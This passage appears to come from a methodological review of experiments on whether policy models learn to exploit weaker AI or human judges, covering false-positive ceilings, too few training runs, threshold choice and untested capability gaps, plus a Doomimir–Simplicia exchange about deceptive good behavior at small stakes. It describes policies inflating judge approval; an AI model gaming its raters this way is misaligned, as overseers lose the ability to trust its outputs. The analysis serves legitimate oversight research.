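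False-positive rates reach a ceiling when the rater is very weak. Wang hit this ceiling when testing a judge smaller than the policy, and so relied on how quickly the policy fooled each judge. Speed has no such ceiling, but it depends on the threshold. Researchers can also choose raters with middling initial error rates, but this excludes the very weak raters that interest pessimists most.

At the other extreme, strong policies may make too few mistakes to study. If a policy gets 97% of 1,000 questions right, only 30 wrong answers remain, and the standard error of a false-positive rate near 50% is about 9 percentage points. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had become poor at separating the best models. Harder questions would produce more mistakes, but experts are less likely to agree on the answers.

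### Too few runs

Whether a policy finds an exploit depends partly on chance. Approval became inflated in three of Zhou's five runs with a Gemma model, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

Suppose 60% of training runs produce a policy that exploits its judge, whatever the policy's size. A researcher who trains one small policy and one large one has a 24% chance (0.4 × 0.6) of seeing only the large one exploit its judge, and the same chance of seeing only the small one do so. Nearly half of such studies would find a difference where none exists. If the true rates were 60% for small policies and 90% for large ones, a researcher would need about 30 runs of each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

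Researchers can afford thirty runs with small models and AI judges, but not with human raters or the largest models, which are the cases people most want to know about. They could at least report how uncertain their results are, but many don't. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

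Fixing the analysis in advance also helps, because it stops researchers from choosing whichever threshold gives the most striking result, but it doesn't guarantee that the threshold is a good one. Wang wrote the main rule before the runs, and it indicated that policy size mattered only under the strong judge. Wang rejected that conclusion because it didn't hold at the other threshold.

### Gaps nobody has tested

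The policies in these experiments were rarely far ahead of their raters. When trained with the judge alone, Kenton and colleagues' policy peaked about 6 points above the judge's own solve rate, and training on the answer key gave a lead of only about 11 points. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges several times smaller, but they used open-ended requests, on which the policies may have fooled the gold judge too.

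Results from small gaps can't rule out a threshold further on. Suppose that exploitation depends on the gap g, in percentage points, as

exploitation = 30% + 60% / (1 + e^(−(g − 40)/5)).

At a gap of 10 points, the second term adds less than 0.2 points to exploitation, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. At a gap of 40, it adds 30 points, which doubles exploitation from 30% to 60%. A researcher with data only up to a gap of 10 would conclude that exploitation stays at 30% as the gap grows.

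Doomimir takes this argument further, saying that a con man who repays a $5 loan may only be hoping to borrow more. Good behavior at small stakes or small gaps would then reveal little about behavior at larger ones. He adds that "Endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate trajectories", meaning that he can be confident about very powerful systems without predicting what present ones will do. Most of the evidence available now therefore can't test his view, which is a reason to ask him for a prediction about some intermediate gap. Simplicia admits that experiments may come from a setting that doesn't apply to future systems, that thought experiments may rest on assumptions that don't apply either, and that she isn't sure which should guide her when they conflict.

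Researchers can test wider gaps by training current models against much older or smaller judges. But a small judge may fail in ways that a person wouldn't, and Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and policy had similar designs and training data, unlike a person and a superhuman AI. If developers use each generation of models to judge the next, however, the gaps in these experiments could be fairly realistic, and researchers would mainly need to extrapolate from one small gap to a long series of them.
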